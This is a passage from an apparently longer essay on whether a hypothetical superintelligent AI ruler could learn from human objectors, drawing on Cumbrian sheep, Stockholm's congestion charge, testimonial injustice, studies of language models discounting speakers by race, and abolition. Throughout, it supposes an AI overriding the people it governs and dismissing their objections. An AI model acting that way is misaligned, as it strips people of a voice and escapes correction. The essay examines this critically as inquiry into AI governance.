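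Knowing whether farmers are reliable in general would not have shown which of these objections were correct. Collins and Evans re-examine the Cumbrian case and others in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, and conclude that technical decisions sometimes need more public involvement and sometimes less.

A superintelligent ruler would presumably know how sheep behave in a pen, but it might still repeat the forecasters' main mistake of trusting a model in conditions where nobody had tested it. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government, so officials who were willing to listen could have learned this.

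### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stories like the Cumbrian one can make objectors look better than they are. According to *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge*, cases in which local people understood a problem better than experts became favourite subjects for researchers. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often local people know better.

Stockholm is a case on the other side. In January 2006 the city began a seven-month trial of charging drivers to enter its centre. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* describes how the small Green party forced the trial through in return for supporting the national government, although the public was against it and the mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. Just before the trial, a poll found 43% of voters in favour. In a referendum seven weeks after it ended, 53% voted to keep the charge,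 according to the Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020).

Stockholm's voters had reason to support the congestion charge beyond getting used to it. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues found in *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006* that congestion fell more than planners had expected, and enough for ordinary people to notice. Support later rose above two-thirds. Edinburgh held its vote before trying a charge, and a clear majority rejected it. If Stockholm is any guide, some of those voters rejected a charge they would have come to like.

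A ruler would have been wrong to defer to Stockholm's objectors in 2005 or to ignore Cumbria's farmers in 1986. In each case, a small or temporary test could have settled much of the dispute. In Cumbria, the scientists could have kept a few sheep in pens for two weeks before designing an experiment that relied on fencing them in.

### Volunteers, opt-outs and delay

In the valley, the ruler might invite 300 residents to try living in the new town for a year while it keeps their old houses ready. But most people who volunteer expect to like the place, and those who would suffer most from moving will stay at home. A small trial also can't show what would happen to the valley's school and shops once everyone had left. A ruler that wanted a particular result could give the volunteers the best houses.

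Letting people opt out protects objectors without anyone having to decide whether they are right. The ruler moves the families who want to go and leaves the rest. It can later compare the two groups, adjusting for the differences that led to their choices. This won't work if the plan needs the whole valley, or if too few people remain to keep a doctor. The ruler could also let the old town's services decline and then count everyone who leaves as having changed their mind.

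Delay is the main option left when a decision is irreversible, but it helps only if the ruler is likely to learn something while it waits. If a delay loses 1 point, then however unsure the ruler is, waiting is worthwhile only if it has more than a one-in-eight chance of exposing a bad move. Objectors can also abuse delay by asking for one study after another until a good plan is abandoned.

### Judging objectors by their record

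A ruler could give more weight to people whose past objections turned out to be correct. Some evidence suggests that people can be more likely to object when something is wrong, even if they can't diagnose the error. A technical fault once gave child-welfare staff in Allegheny County wrong risk scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

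People differ greatly in how well they spot an algorithm's mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. When they overrode it, 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% did no better than chance. The judges who beat the algorithm resembled their colleagues in politics, experience and demographics, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on information the algorithm did not have, such as defendants' mental health and finances. A ruler that looked only at the judges' average performance would have ignored these judges along with the rest.

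Such a record is hard to build, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this problem "selective labels", in which past decisions hide some of the outcomes. Angelova and colleagues got round it because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges released defendants similar to those strict judges detained, which showed roughly what the detained ones would have done. In the valley, if the ruler heeds an objection and the town stays, nobody learns how the move would have gone.

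Luck can also look like skill. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, since the outcome depends partly on chance. If 10,000 residents each guessed at random whether ten plans would fail, about ten residents would be right every time. Once people knew the ruler was tracking their accuracy, they might object only to plans that were sure to fail and stay silent on uncertain ones, where objections would be most useful.

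### Objections the ruler did not expect

If the ruler's model failed to predict an objection, the model may be missing something. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a robot arm carrying a cup. A person keeps pushing the arm down because they want the cup near the table, but the robot's model doesn't include distance from the table. Even a robot that is uncertain about what people want is usually built to assume that one of its hypotheses is correct. Bobu and colleagues' robot also estimates how well its hypotheses explain the push. If none explains it well, the robot infers that its model is incomplete.

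*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes robots that learn less from a person's push when they cannot interpret the correction, which kept them from drawing false lessons. This rule is sensible for a robot arm but dangerous for a ruler, which would discount the objections that ought to make it stop. When a ruler cannot interpret an objection, it should instead pause the plan and ask more questions.

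The method also gets weaker as the model gets richer. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with more hypotheses can more easily explain a person's input fairly well and dismiss the rest as noise, even when the person wants something it can't represent. Only much more input, of different kinds, would reveal the error. The trial-period test that Milli and colleagues proposed has a similar limit. It works for robots that act on whichever explanation best fits a person's orders, because such robots nearly always obey the first order if their model is right. Milli and colleagues could not find an equally simple test for a robot that reasons ideally.

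People could exploit a rule that rewards surprise by objecting at random, since nobody can predict a coin toss.

### Granting objections at random

If the ruler chooses which objections to reconsider, its blind spot may affect that choice too. It can avoid this by randomly selecting some of the objections it has overruled, granting them, and seeing what happens.

A South African lender did something similar with loan applications. It normally rejected about half of those from new customers. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes an experiment in which loan officers received computer instructions to approve a random selection of applicants they had just turned down. Six to twelve months later, those applicants were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry than those who stayed rejected, though they did worse on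 measures of depression and stress. The loans also appeared to be profitable. The officers had been rejecting people who were worth lending to, and the lender could not have learned this from the rejections alone.

Suppose 5% of the objections that the ruler overrules are correct, and granting an objection reveals whether it is correct. The chance that 100 random grants contain no correct objection is then 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the ruler finds none in 100 grants, it can be fairly sure that the true rate is below 5%. It would need a few more grants before it could stop the trials, because if the rate were 2.5%, even 119 grants would have about a 5% chance of containing no correct objection.

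For decisions as important as the valley's, granting 100 objections this way would give up 950 points of benefit to prevent 200 points of harm. The ruler would do better to grant objections temporarily, or to draw lots among small decisions, although its errors on those may not resemble its errors on large ones. Some grants also show the ruler only one of the two outcomes. If a town stays, the ruler sees how staying turned out but not how moving would have, so it has to compare many such towns with similar ones that moved.

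The South African experiment also shows how a lottery can go wrong. Loan officers first set aside the applicants they considered hopeless, and only the "marginal" ones entered the draw. A ruler that did the same might exclude every objection in its blind spot, because those could be the ones that seem most absurd to it. The officers also often overrode the draw, approving only 53% of the applications it selected for approval. Objectors could submit the same complaint a hundred times to improve their odds. Someone independent of the ruler would need to run the draw and enforce the result.

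### Who scores the results

All of these methods require someone to decide whether things went well. If the ruler judges this by a mistaken idea of welfare, testing can make it more confident in its mistake. Suppose its measure still leaves out the residents' attachment to the graves. The volunteers come back healthier and richer, so the ruler records a success and lowers its estimate of the chance that the move is bad almost to zero. Granting overruled objections at random would fail in the same way. If 5% of them are correct but the ruler can recognise only one in ten of the correct ones even after granting them, the chance that it finds no correct objections in 100 grants rises from 0.6% to about 61%.

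The later history of the Cumbrian restrictions shows how long people can keep using an unsuitable measure. For more than two decades, officials tested sheep against a fixed limit on radioactivity per kilogram. Nisbet thinks the limit was right for the emergency but says officials then kept it without question. The food regulator finally estimated the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of the lamb. The average was less than a tenth of the level that usually causes concern, and the regulator lifted the restrictions. More tests against the old limit could not have shown that the dose was so low, because they only identified which sheep exceeded the limit.

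It is safer to let the people affected judge the results, as Stockholm's voters did after the city switched the charge off. In the valley, while their old houses were still standing, the volunteers could decide whether to stay in the new town. They would take the graves into account even if the ruler's measure left them out. But their decision would be an independent check only if the ruler had not changed what they wanted in the meantime.

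## Credibility denied to less capable objectors

A ruler that asks the residents how a trial went still has to decide how much to believe them, and it may believe them too little.

### Testimonial injustice

Fricker (2007) gives the standard philosophical account of testimonial injustice, in which a hearer wrongs a speaker by believing them less than they deserve because of prejudice. The gap between how much a speaker is believed and how much their reliability warrants is called a credibility deficit. A central example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom an all-white jury convicts although he is telling the truth.

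Prejudice can also exclude people before they speak, when hearers never think to ask them anything. A ruler that expected nothing useful from the valley's residents might survey the soil, the river and the houses without ever holding a meeting. The residents could not then build up a record of being right, so they would have no chance to change its low opinion of them.

In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, the philosopher Kristie Dotson distinguishes several ways in which hearers silence members of oppressed groups. In one, which she calls testimonial smothering, speakers limit their testimony to what they think the audience can understand. For example, a resident who cares most about her parents' graves may complain to the ruler about bus routes instead, because she expects it to understand that complaint. The ruler then refutes the complaint, records her objection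 as mistaken, and never learns of her concern about the graves.

Joly Chock and Matheson point out in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* that smothering is a form of paternalism, because the speaker interferes with the audience's inquiry for the audience's own good and without consulting it. In the valley, this would oddly make the residents the paternalists.

### Deserved and undeserved discounts

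Ignoring people who don't know what they are talking about is not unjust. If a superintelligence could learn nothing from human opinions about physics, giving them no weight would be accurate, and nobody would have grounds for complaint. Much of the ruler's discounting of human opinions might be deserved for the same reason.

A discount becomes a credibility deficit when the ruler judges a speaker by a poor record in one domain on a question from another domain where the speaker is reliable. Suppose four-fifths of the residents' past judgments were about engineering, where they did no better than chance. The rest were about life in the town, where they were right 60% of the time, whether the plan was good or bad. Overall, they were right 52% of the time. A ruler that applied this figure to the move would give each objection a likelihood ratio of 52 to 48, or about 1.1. An objection about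 life in the town deserves a ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

The seemingly small difference between 52% and 60% compounds. Suppose again that the ruler starts 90% confident that the move is good and asks ten residents separately.

| Objections among the ten | Ruler's confidence at the deserved ratio of 1.5 | Ruler's confidence at a ratio of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 88% |
| 8 | 44% | 84% |
| 9 | 26% | 81% |
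| 10 | 13.5% | 78% |

At the deserved ratio, seven objections are enough to bring the ruler's confidence below the 80% that the move needs. At the lower ratio, the ruler goes ahead unless all ten residents object. If nine object, it still makes the move, which then has an expected loss of 27 points.

Asking more people would help unless the ruler gave their objections no weight, in which case no number of them would change its mind. If the move were bad, about 60 of 100 residents would object, and if they judged independently, even a likelihood ratio of 1.1 would lower the ruler's confidence in the move to about 57%.

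The ruler can also discount residents' objections unfairly because it judges their track record itself. If it marked every objection it couldn't understand as a mistake, the residents would have a poor record, which it would then use to discount their next objection. Philosophers often describe a prejudice as a belief about a group that resists counter-evidence. This ruler would have such a belief without any ill will, because it would count evidence against the belief as evidence for it.

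### Surgery on newborn babies

Doctors once discounted babies' responses to pain in much the same way. According to *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain*, health professionals in the 1980s took newborns' responses to discomfort for muscle reflexes. In a 1987 review, Anand and Hickey listed other traditional arguments: that early studies had concluded the responses did not involve the cortex, that newborns might not remember pain, and that a high pain threshold might protect them during birth. Anyone who accepted the reflex theory could not treat a baby's crying as evidence of pain.

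One common operation on premature babies closes the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally shuts soon after birth. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami et al., 2017) reports that in the 1980s, 77% of newborns who had this operation received muscle relaxants, either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants paralyse patients without relieving pain, so these babies could not flinch if they felt it.

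Kanwaljeet Anand, then a doctoral student at Oxford, measured the babies' hormones instead. His 1985 thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia*, reports that 29 newborns had larger but shorter hormonal and metabolic responses to surgery than adults do. In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Anand and colleagues reported a trial of 16 premature babies. All had the ductus operation with nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller. The other eight had significantly larger stress responses and suffered circulatory and metabolic complications afterwards.

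Yuki and colleagues describe two further trials. In one, 36 newborns had other kinds of surgery with or without the anaesthetic halothane, and those without it had more complications, including stomach bleeding and irregular heartbeats. In the other, which involved heart surgery, none of the 30 babies under deep anaesthesia died after the operation, while four of the 15 under light anaesthesia did.

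Stress hormones are not a direct measure of pain, because they also rise in response to things like blood loss. But the trials showed that babies did better, as measured by complications and deaths, when doctors treated them as if they could feel pain. Complications and deaths are bad whatever babies feel, so doctors could judge the treatment without settling what a baby's cry meant.

Disbelief in newborns' pain was only one reason why doctors operated on them without anaesthesia. According to the review *Fetal Pain*, many clinicians cited the risks of opioids rather than evidence that newborns could not feel pain. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, gives the trials equal importance in changing practice with personal stories such as that of Jill Lawson, whose premature son Jeffery died after open-heart surgery without anaesthesia. Newborns fit the idea of testimonial injustice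 only loosely, because they can't testify and needed someone like Lawson to object for them.

### False beliefs about other people's pain

Doctors may discount patients' pain even when the patients are adults who can describe it. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an emergency-room study in which 57% of Black patients with broken limbs received painkillers, compared with 74% of white patients who reported similar pain.

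Researchers looked for a cause by asking 222 white American medical students and junior doctors to read two invented cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white one. One patient had a broken ankle and the other a kidney stone. The participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a painkiller. The researchers then checked these recommendations against the advice of ten experienced physicians. The participants also rated 11 false statements about biological differences between Black and white people, such as that Black people have thicker skin.

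Half of the participants thought that at least one of the false statements was possibly true. Those who believed more of them rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and were about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right treatment for the Black patient. Those who believed fewer rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, but their treatment recommendations were equally accurate for both patients. The two errors in pain ratings roughly cancelled out, so the average ratings showed no clear bias. These effects are modest and come from written cases, not real patients.

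The bias does not seem to require hostility. In most of the earlier studies that Hoffman and colleagues review, people's racial attitudes did not predict how they judged pain. In *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (2012), Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz found that both Black and white Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. The researchers traced this assumption to beliefs about status and hardship, not race as such. A kind ruler could make a similar mistake if it had a false theory of what people in the valley can feel.

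### How language models weigh speakers

A defender of the ruler could reply that these are human failings. They could argue that a well-calibrated machine, one that is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, would give each speaker the weight the evidence supported and so would not be prejudiced. Today's language models are far from perfectly calibrated, but they give some idea of what can go wrong.

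*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) provides some support for the defender. The study gave language models fact-checked political claims and varied only the job of the person who posted them, such as line cook or accountant. None of seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google doubted people with lower-status jobs more than those with higher-status jobs.

Two open models became more suspicious of lower-status posters, by less than one percentage point, after developers used similar training recipes to turn them into assistants. AlDahoul and Zaki looked inside one of them and found that it had detected the poster's job equally well before this training. The training reversed the effect of a lower-status job, which had nudged the original model towards "true" but nudged the trained model towards "false".

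*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger bias. The models had to judge whether a coloured chip came from an urn of mostly red chips or one of mostly blue chips. Each model saw one chip, and a simulated participant reported the colour of another. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model did not know this and had to estimate how reliable the participant was. An estimate of 50% meant ignoring the report, since a coin toss would be just as informative. The researchers varied the description of the participant but kept the evidence the same.

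The gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort. It ignored 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white, often explaining that it was not taking race into account. When it did assess participants, it trusted Black participants slightly more (85% against 81%), so an audit of only those cases would have found a small bias in their favour. Claude Opus 5 never ignored a report, and GPT-5.6 Terra ignored white participants somewhat more often than Black ones.

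Instructions made the problem worse. When the researchers warned Luna, running at low effort, that reports were not always accurate, the share of Black participants it ignored rose from 34% to 72%, and the share of white participants from 13% to 37%. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it ignored most participants in every group.

Feedback worked much better. In a version with twelve rounds, Arnold and colleagues scored each model's estimates and told it after every round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below two percentage points in four of the five configurations they tested. When they scored Luna but never revealed the truth, it ignored almost everyone from the first round to the last.

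*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) argues that models learn from their training data which sources people find credible, and warns that institutions may drown out marginalised individuals even when the individuals are more credible. Hiding speakers' identities might not prevent this, because models can infer identity from a few words. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models used such cues to apply different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms.

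### What calibration leaves open

A superintelligence could presumably avoid Luna's mistakes. But it could be well calibrated on average and still assign people a credibility deficit on some subjects. The ruler that put the residents' accuracy at 52% was right about their record as a whole, yet it gave their views on engineering too much weight and their views on life in the town too little.

The defender can answer that a properly calibrated ruler would, by definition, give every kind of speaker the credibility they merit on every kind of question. Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that a hearer can do a speaker an injustice even then, but the ruler's decisions would at least not suffer from giving testimony less weight than it deserves.

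To become that accurate, however, the ruler would have to find out how often people had been right, and that is hardest to check where they are most likely to know something it doesn't. Nobody can show the ruler a fact that settles whether the graves were worth staying for, the way the researchers could show Luna the chip.

Without such feedback, the ruler's initial level of trust matters a great deal, because the ruler would have no reason to change it. In the urn game, some models began by distrusting everyone and others by trusting everyone, and both kinds adjusted once they saw which reports were true. Starting at 50%, which may look impartial, means ignoring everything the residents say.

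## Moral progress begun by dissenters

Moral disputes like the one over the graves are hard to settle, but people have settled some and can now see who was right. On slavery, the people with the most power and education were badly wrong for centuries. European traders shipped about twelve million Africans across the Atlantic, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, and 10–15% died on the voyage. The enslaved had the most reason to object, but their opinions carried almost no weight with those in power.

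If rulers have often needed correction from people they did not take seriously, a ruler who knows more and reasons better than others may still get moral questions wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has developed this argument in the most detail, using the abolition of slavery as her main case.

### Why the abolitionists' arguments failed

In a 2015 address, *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, Anderson examined how American slaveholders responded to white abolitionists. The abolitionists appealed to abstract principles such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God, which slavery's defenders could accept while denying that slavery violated them. In 1853 a Presbyterian minister told his church's General Assembly that slavery could be compatible with the Golden Rule. Asking a master to imagine being a slave did not help either, because a master who thought his slaves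 unfit for freedom could say that in their place he would want a kind master. White abolitionists were also in a weak position to attack the racist and biblical assumptions behind slavery, because they shared many of them.

The South Carolina politician John C. Calhoun went further and called slavery "a positive good", according to an EBSCO research guide. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson describes the many volumes in which slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than northern wage workers because owners would not cast slaves out when the price of cotton fell.

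Anderson thinks people's actions refuted this claim better than any argument did. Enslaved people kept escaping to the north, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. People who disagreed about God or race could still draw the same conclusion from this. It is the same kind of evidence as the lame chickens eating more of the drugged feed, except that the fugitives also risked their lives for what they chose.

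### How power biases judgment

Anderson's explanation for the slaveholders' blindness comes from the philosopher John Dewey. On this account, people who can enforce their demands without answering to anyone find it extremely hard to distinguish what is right from what they want. When a principle gets in their way, they distort the principle or the facts, often without noticing. Tam sets out this explanation in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* before criticising it.

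Anderson's most telling example is an opponent of slavery, the French Enlightenment thinker Nicolas de Condorcet. He agreed that slavery violated human rights but wanted to phase it out so slowly that most people born into it would remain slaves for decades. He imagined that if freed at once, they would form mobs and take revenge, and the colonial economy would collapse. He also imagined that their masters, whose rapes and murders he condemned, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because he thought anything less violated their rights.

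Anderson sees this difference as a sign of bias. Condorcet could have replied that giving women the vote would not ruin an economy, but that would not explain why he trusted the masters as teachers. According to Tam, Anderson thinks Condorcet erred because he was both more privileged than the slaves and isolated from them.

Her remedy is what she calls contention, in which people complain about the rules imposed on them, demand new ones and disrupt life under the old ones. Petitions, strikes, boycotts, escapes and rebellions all count. She thinks the oppressed themselves must take part, partly because the powerful will talk forever unless disruption stops them from carrying on as usual. She also thinks the oppressed see what their allies miss. White abolitionists often saw slavery as cruelty that called for pity and protection, and Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding dignity and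 full political rights.

Resistance by enslaved people in the French Caribbean and the American South pushed authorities to grant them a few rights, even while slavery continued. These included free Saturday afternoons and a formal way to complain about abuse.

Anderson's theory of morality also gives refusal special weight as evidence. She thinks the moral rules governing how people treat each other are those that everyone could accept together. What people can accept is partly a factual question, which philosophers are badly placed to answer. One person's dislike of a rule shows little, but resistance by hundreds of thousands is strong evidence that the rule is unacceptable. Someone who thinks morality is only about maximising welfare would treat this resistance as weaker evidence, since people can refuse things that are good for them.

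Calling a change progress because it led to what we now believe risks circularity. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid this by judging the process instead of the result. A change deserves more trust if it came from reducing bias or from "experiments in living", in which people try out new rules and see whether they can live with them. She compares this with double-blind drug trials, whose results can still be wrong but are more reliable than a doctor's hopeful impressions.

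### What freed people taught about freedom

The end of slavery set off several such experiments. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out what free labour would be like, and Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people's disputes over work changed the answer.

Governments often had a narrow idea of freedom. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, freed people resisted when the Black general Toussaint Louverture told them to resume plantation work under a military system. According to *The Project of Universal History*, women there demanded the same pay as men, arguing that they did the same tasks for the same hours. The European custom was to pay women two-thirds as much.

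*A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) describes how the British government made former slaves in Jamaica serve an "apprenticeship" from 1834, which lasted four to six years depending on their occupation. Most British supporters of emancipation thought freed people would have to learn the value of wages. According to EuropeNow's *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, the Emancipation Act banned strikes and slow-downs, and magistrates could punish vague offences such as "indolence".

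Where freed people could get land, many preferred to farm it for themselves. Svabek finds that freed people in the United States thought they needed land for privacy, self-reliance and building communities. White observers saw shorter working hours and smaller plantation harvests and concluded that Black people were lazy or unfit for freedom. Anderson points out that people who had been worked to exhaustion had good reasons to rest, spend time with their families and grow food instead of sugar. They also wanted to be their own bosses, an ideal that white people admired in themselves. Judging emancipation by sugar exports would therefore have meant counting much of this freedom as failure.

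Anderson concludes that in all three countries, freed people's participation led to freer working arrangements than many white abolitionists would have set up from their principles alone, and partly corrected racist beliefs about freed people. This is perhaps her best evidence that dissent supplied information. Reformers who already agreed that slavery was wrong still had to learn from freed people what freedom required, and they learned much of it because freed people refused to work on the terms offered.

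### How Britain abolished slavery

British abolition shows more clearly how information and leverage worked together. Quakers were among the earliest organised opponents of slavery, although many had owned slaves. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown explains that they had no fixed doctrine and made more room for dissenters than other churches did. Purists could therefore make giving up slaves a test of being a good Quaker. For decades this had little effect on other Britons, who found Quakers odd.

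In 1787 Quakers and other reformers, including Thomas Clarkson and Granville Sharp, founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Its campaigners published witnesses' accounts and a diagram of a slave ship, the Brookes, with 454 people packed into the hold. In 1788 Parliament received about a hundred petitions against the trade and limited how many captives a ship could carry. In 1792 it received 519 petitions, with about 390,000 signatures. The House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords blocked the plan, and Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807.

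In 1791, enslaved people in Saint-Domingue began the largest and most successful slave revolt in history. Two years later, French commissioners desperate to contain the fighting abolished slavery there, The New York Review of Books recounts, and France soon extended abolition to its whole empire. Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies in 1802. Saint-Domingue became independent as Haiti in 1804 and, according to Public Books' *How Haiti Destroyed Slavery and Led the Way to Freedom*, became the first nation to abolish slavery permanently. In Britain, the revolt probably delayed reform at first, because defenders of the slave trade blamed antislavery talk for the bloodshed.

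Slavery itself continued in the British colonies. In late December 1831, Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, organised a strike for wages that grew into an uprising of perhaps 60,000 people. The rebels killed about 14 white people. Soldiers and militia killed some 200 rebels, and courts had more than 300 executed. In 1833 Parliament received over 5,000 antislavery petitions and passed an act to end slavery from August 1834. The act granted £20 million in compensation to the slaveholders and none to the slaves.

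| Dissent | Information | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Quaker dissent, before 1787 | Even slaveholders could come to see slavery as wrong | Strong over fellow Quakers, almost none over anyone else |
| Petitions of 1788 and 1792 | Hundreds of thousands of Britons cared enough to sign | Public embarrassment for Parliament, though most signers could not vote |
| Haitian Revolution, 1791–1804 | Enslaved people could organise, fight and found a state | Enough to end slavery in Haiti; in Britain, mainly fear of another revolt |
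| Jamaican uprising, 1831–32 | Enslaved people wanted wages and freedom, not a milder slavery | The prospect of more revolts and of having to suppress them |

Neither information nor revolt was enough by itself. The petitions of 1792 gave Parliament plenty of information, but it still took 15 years to act. Earlier risings had barely slowed the growth of the plantations, according to History News Network. By 1833 the government faced both a mass campaign at home and the recent memory of the uprising in Jamaica. The House of Commons had also just been reformed, which makes it hard to say how much the uprising contributed.

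### Hierarchs and resisters

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2025), in the introduction to *Ideology and Revolution*, describes the general pattern as a struggle between "hierarchs", who hold unequal power, and "resisters", who deliberately try to limit or remove it. Both sides build coalitions and use moral ideas to justify themselves, and over time their struggle changes moral concepts and the institutions that embody them. Each side sometimes gains by admitting groups it used to exclude. In Saint-Domingue, for instance, Louverture's forces switched sides to join the French Republic after it abolished slavery. On this account, the powerful often recognise people's claims partly because they need allies, and a ruler that needed no allies would lack that reason.

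Resisters do not always begin with a principle. Buchanan cites the crowds in France who demanded cheaper bread just before the 1789 revolution and had no general theory of what the state owed them. Later protests about material hardship helped produce the idea that governments should protect people from the worst effects of markets. A ruler that listened only to well-reasoned objections would have missed the early signs of this change.

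Buchanan gives two cautions about what the pattern can prove. He explains how the struggle changes morality, but deciding whether a particular change is for the better takes a separate moral judgment. He also sees no guarantee of improvement, unlike Karl Marx, who seems to have thought that history was bound to end in a better society. Gains can be reversed, as when Napoleon restored slavery eight years after France had abolished it. Hierarchies also often weaken for reasons other than resistance, such as war or a failed harvest.

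### Did the powerful learn anything?

Anderson assumes that the British public had something to learn about right and wrong. One of her favourite examples is John Newton, a slave-ship captain and devout Christian. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he had no scruples about the slave trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously.

Tam doubts that Newton was typical, or even that the movement changed his mind, since Newton may have turned against the trade before he said so publicly in 1788. By then, most Britons already thought slavery was cruel. Its defenders in Parliament avoided moral arguments and talked about the economy. Brown points to similar evidence from the 1770s, when British and American politicians blamed each other for slavery, which made sense only if both sides thought there was something wrong with it. He compares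 this with eating meat today, which many people still do even though they think it is cruel.

Tam thinks a shared norm held Britons back. They took pride in a nation that protected property and prospered from trade, and each expected the others to support it. Norms like this can override both conscience and self-interest. For example, some restaurant owners in the segregated American South could have made more money by serving Black customers, but refused because other white people expected them to. Some of these owners later lobbied for the law that banned segregation.

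Tam argues that abolitionists succeeded by appealing to Britons' national identity. They said that British freedom meant freedom from arbitrary power, and cited a judgment by Lord Mansfield that the public took to mean English law did not allow slavery. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote influential books, but nearly all the people who signed petitions and boycotted sugar were white. The kind of moral reasoning Anderson describes was therefore not enough, and the oppressed played a smaller direct part in the campaign than her theory requires.

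This objection is strong against Anderson's account of 1807 but weaker against her account of emancipation, where revolts and freed people's demands mattered more. Tam also concedes that if no one in a group sees that a norm is wrong, the group may need outsiders to challenge it. If Tam is right about Britain, the movement worked in large part by getting people to act on what they already knew. A single ruler would have no peers to conform to, but several AI systems that shared power might each see that a policy was wrong and keep to it because the others did.

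### Reformers and economics

Others give more credit to reformers within the elite. Clarkson and the politician William Wilberforce were educated, well-connected men who persuaded people like themselves. The oppressed also do not always have to fight for themselves. Animals and young children gained legal protection, and newborn babies gained anaesthesia, without campaigning for it. But elite reformers could see that slavery should end without seeing what should replace it. Brown says that none of the British abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Nearly all expected them to go on working much as before, and almost all believed in racial inferiority.

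If abolition had economic causes, dissenters did less to bring it about. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once its sugar colonies had become less valuable. That timing fits the slave trade badly, since Brown notes that the movement against the trade arose when it was at its height. Still, Huber, in *Looking back, looking forward*, reports the philosopher Robin Celikates's criticism that Anderson underrates demographic, economic and geopolitical causes, as well as slaves' own efforts to subvert the system rather than persuade anyone. Huber considers the historical evidence inconclusive and adds that even a correct explanation of abolition might not apply to later struggles.

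### The movements left out

Abolition is also a single case, and people chose to study it because the dissenters were right. According to 80,000 Hours, Brown thinks a lasting moral campaign against slavery arose only once, then spread to the rest of the world. That makes it hard to tell which parts of the story were necessary.

Movements that most people now think mistaken can look much like those that led to moral progress. In 1853 Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales. Many working-class parents refused and paid fines or went to prison, and tens of thousands marched against the law in Leicester in 1885. Officials and doctors had more power and education than the protesters, often despised them, and enforced the law most harshly against the poor. In 1898 Parliament let parents opt out on grounds of conscience. The protesters had a serious complaint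 about compulsion, and the vaccine of the time sometimes caused infections, but they were wrong to think it useless against smallpox.

The history of abolition shows people resisting an unjust policy, but a ruler would also need to know how often people resist just ones to work out a likelihood ratio for mass resistance. If 90% of seriously unjust policies and 60% of just but unpopular ones provoked mass resistance, the ratio would be 1.5, making it no stronger as evidence than one valley resident's objection. If only 10% of the just but unpopular ones did, the ratio would be 9, enough to lower the ruler's confidence that a policy is just from 90% to 50%. Nobody has compiled a list of movements complete enough to show which ratio is closer to the truth.

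Some forms of dissent are probably right much more often than others. People protest for many reasons, including rumours, but it would be very strange for thousands of people to risk death to leave a place where they were better off. The evidence from escapes is therefore stronger than the evidence that mass movements in general tend to be right.

### Less power and less ability

The largest difference between slavery and rule by a superintelligence is that the enslaved lacked power, not ability. Masters kept many of them from learning to read and then cited their ignorance as a reason to rule them. Equiano answered the masters' arguments in print once he had the chance. Abolition shows how badly rulers can go wrong when they falsely believe that their subjects are inferior. A superintelligent ruler's subjects really would be inferior to it, at least in reasoning, and the history of abolition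 contains no case of that kind.

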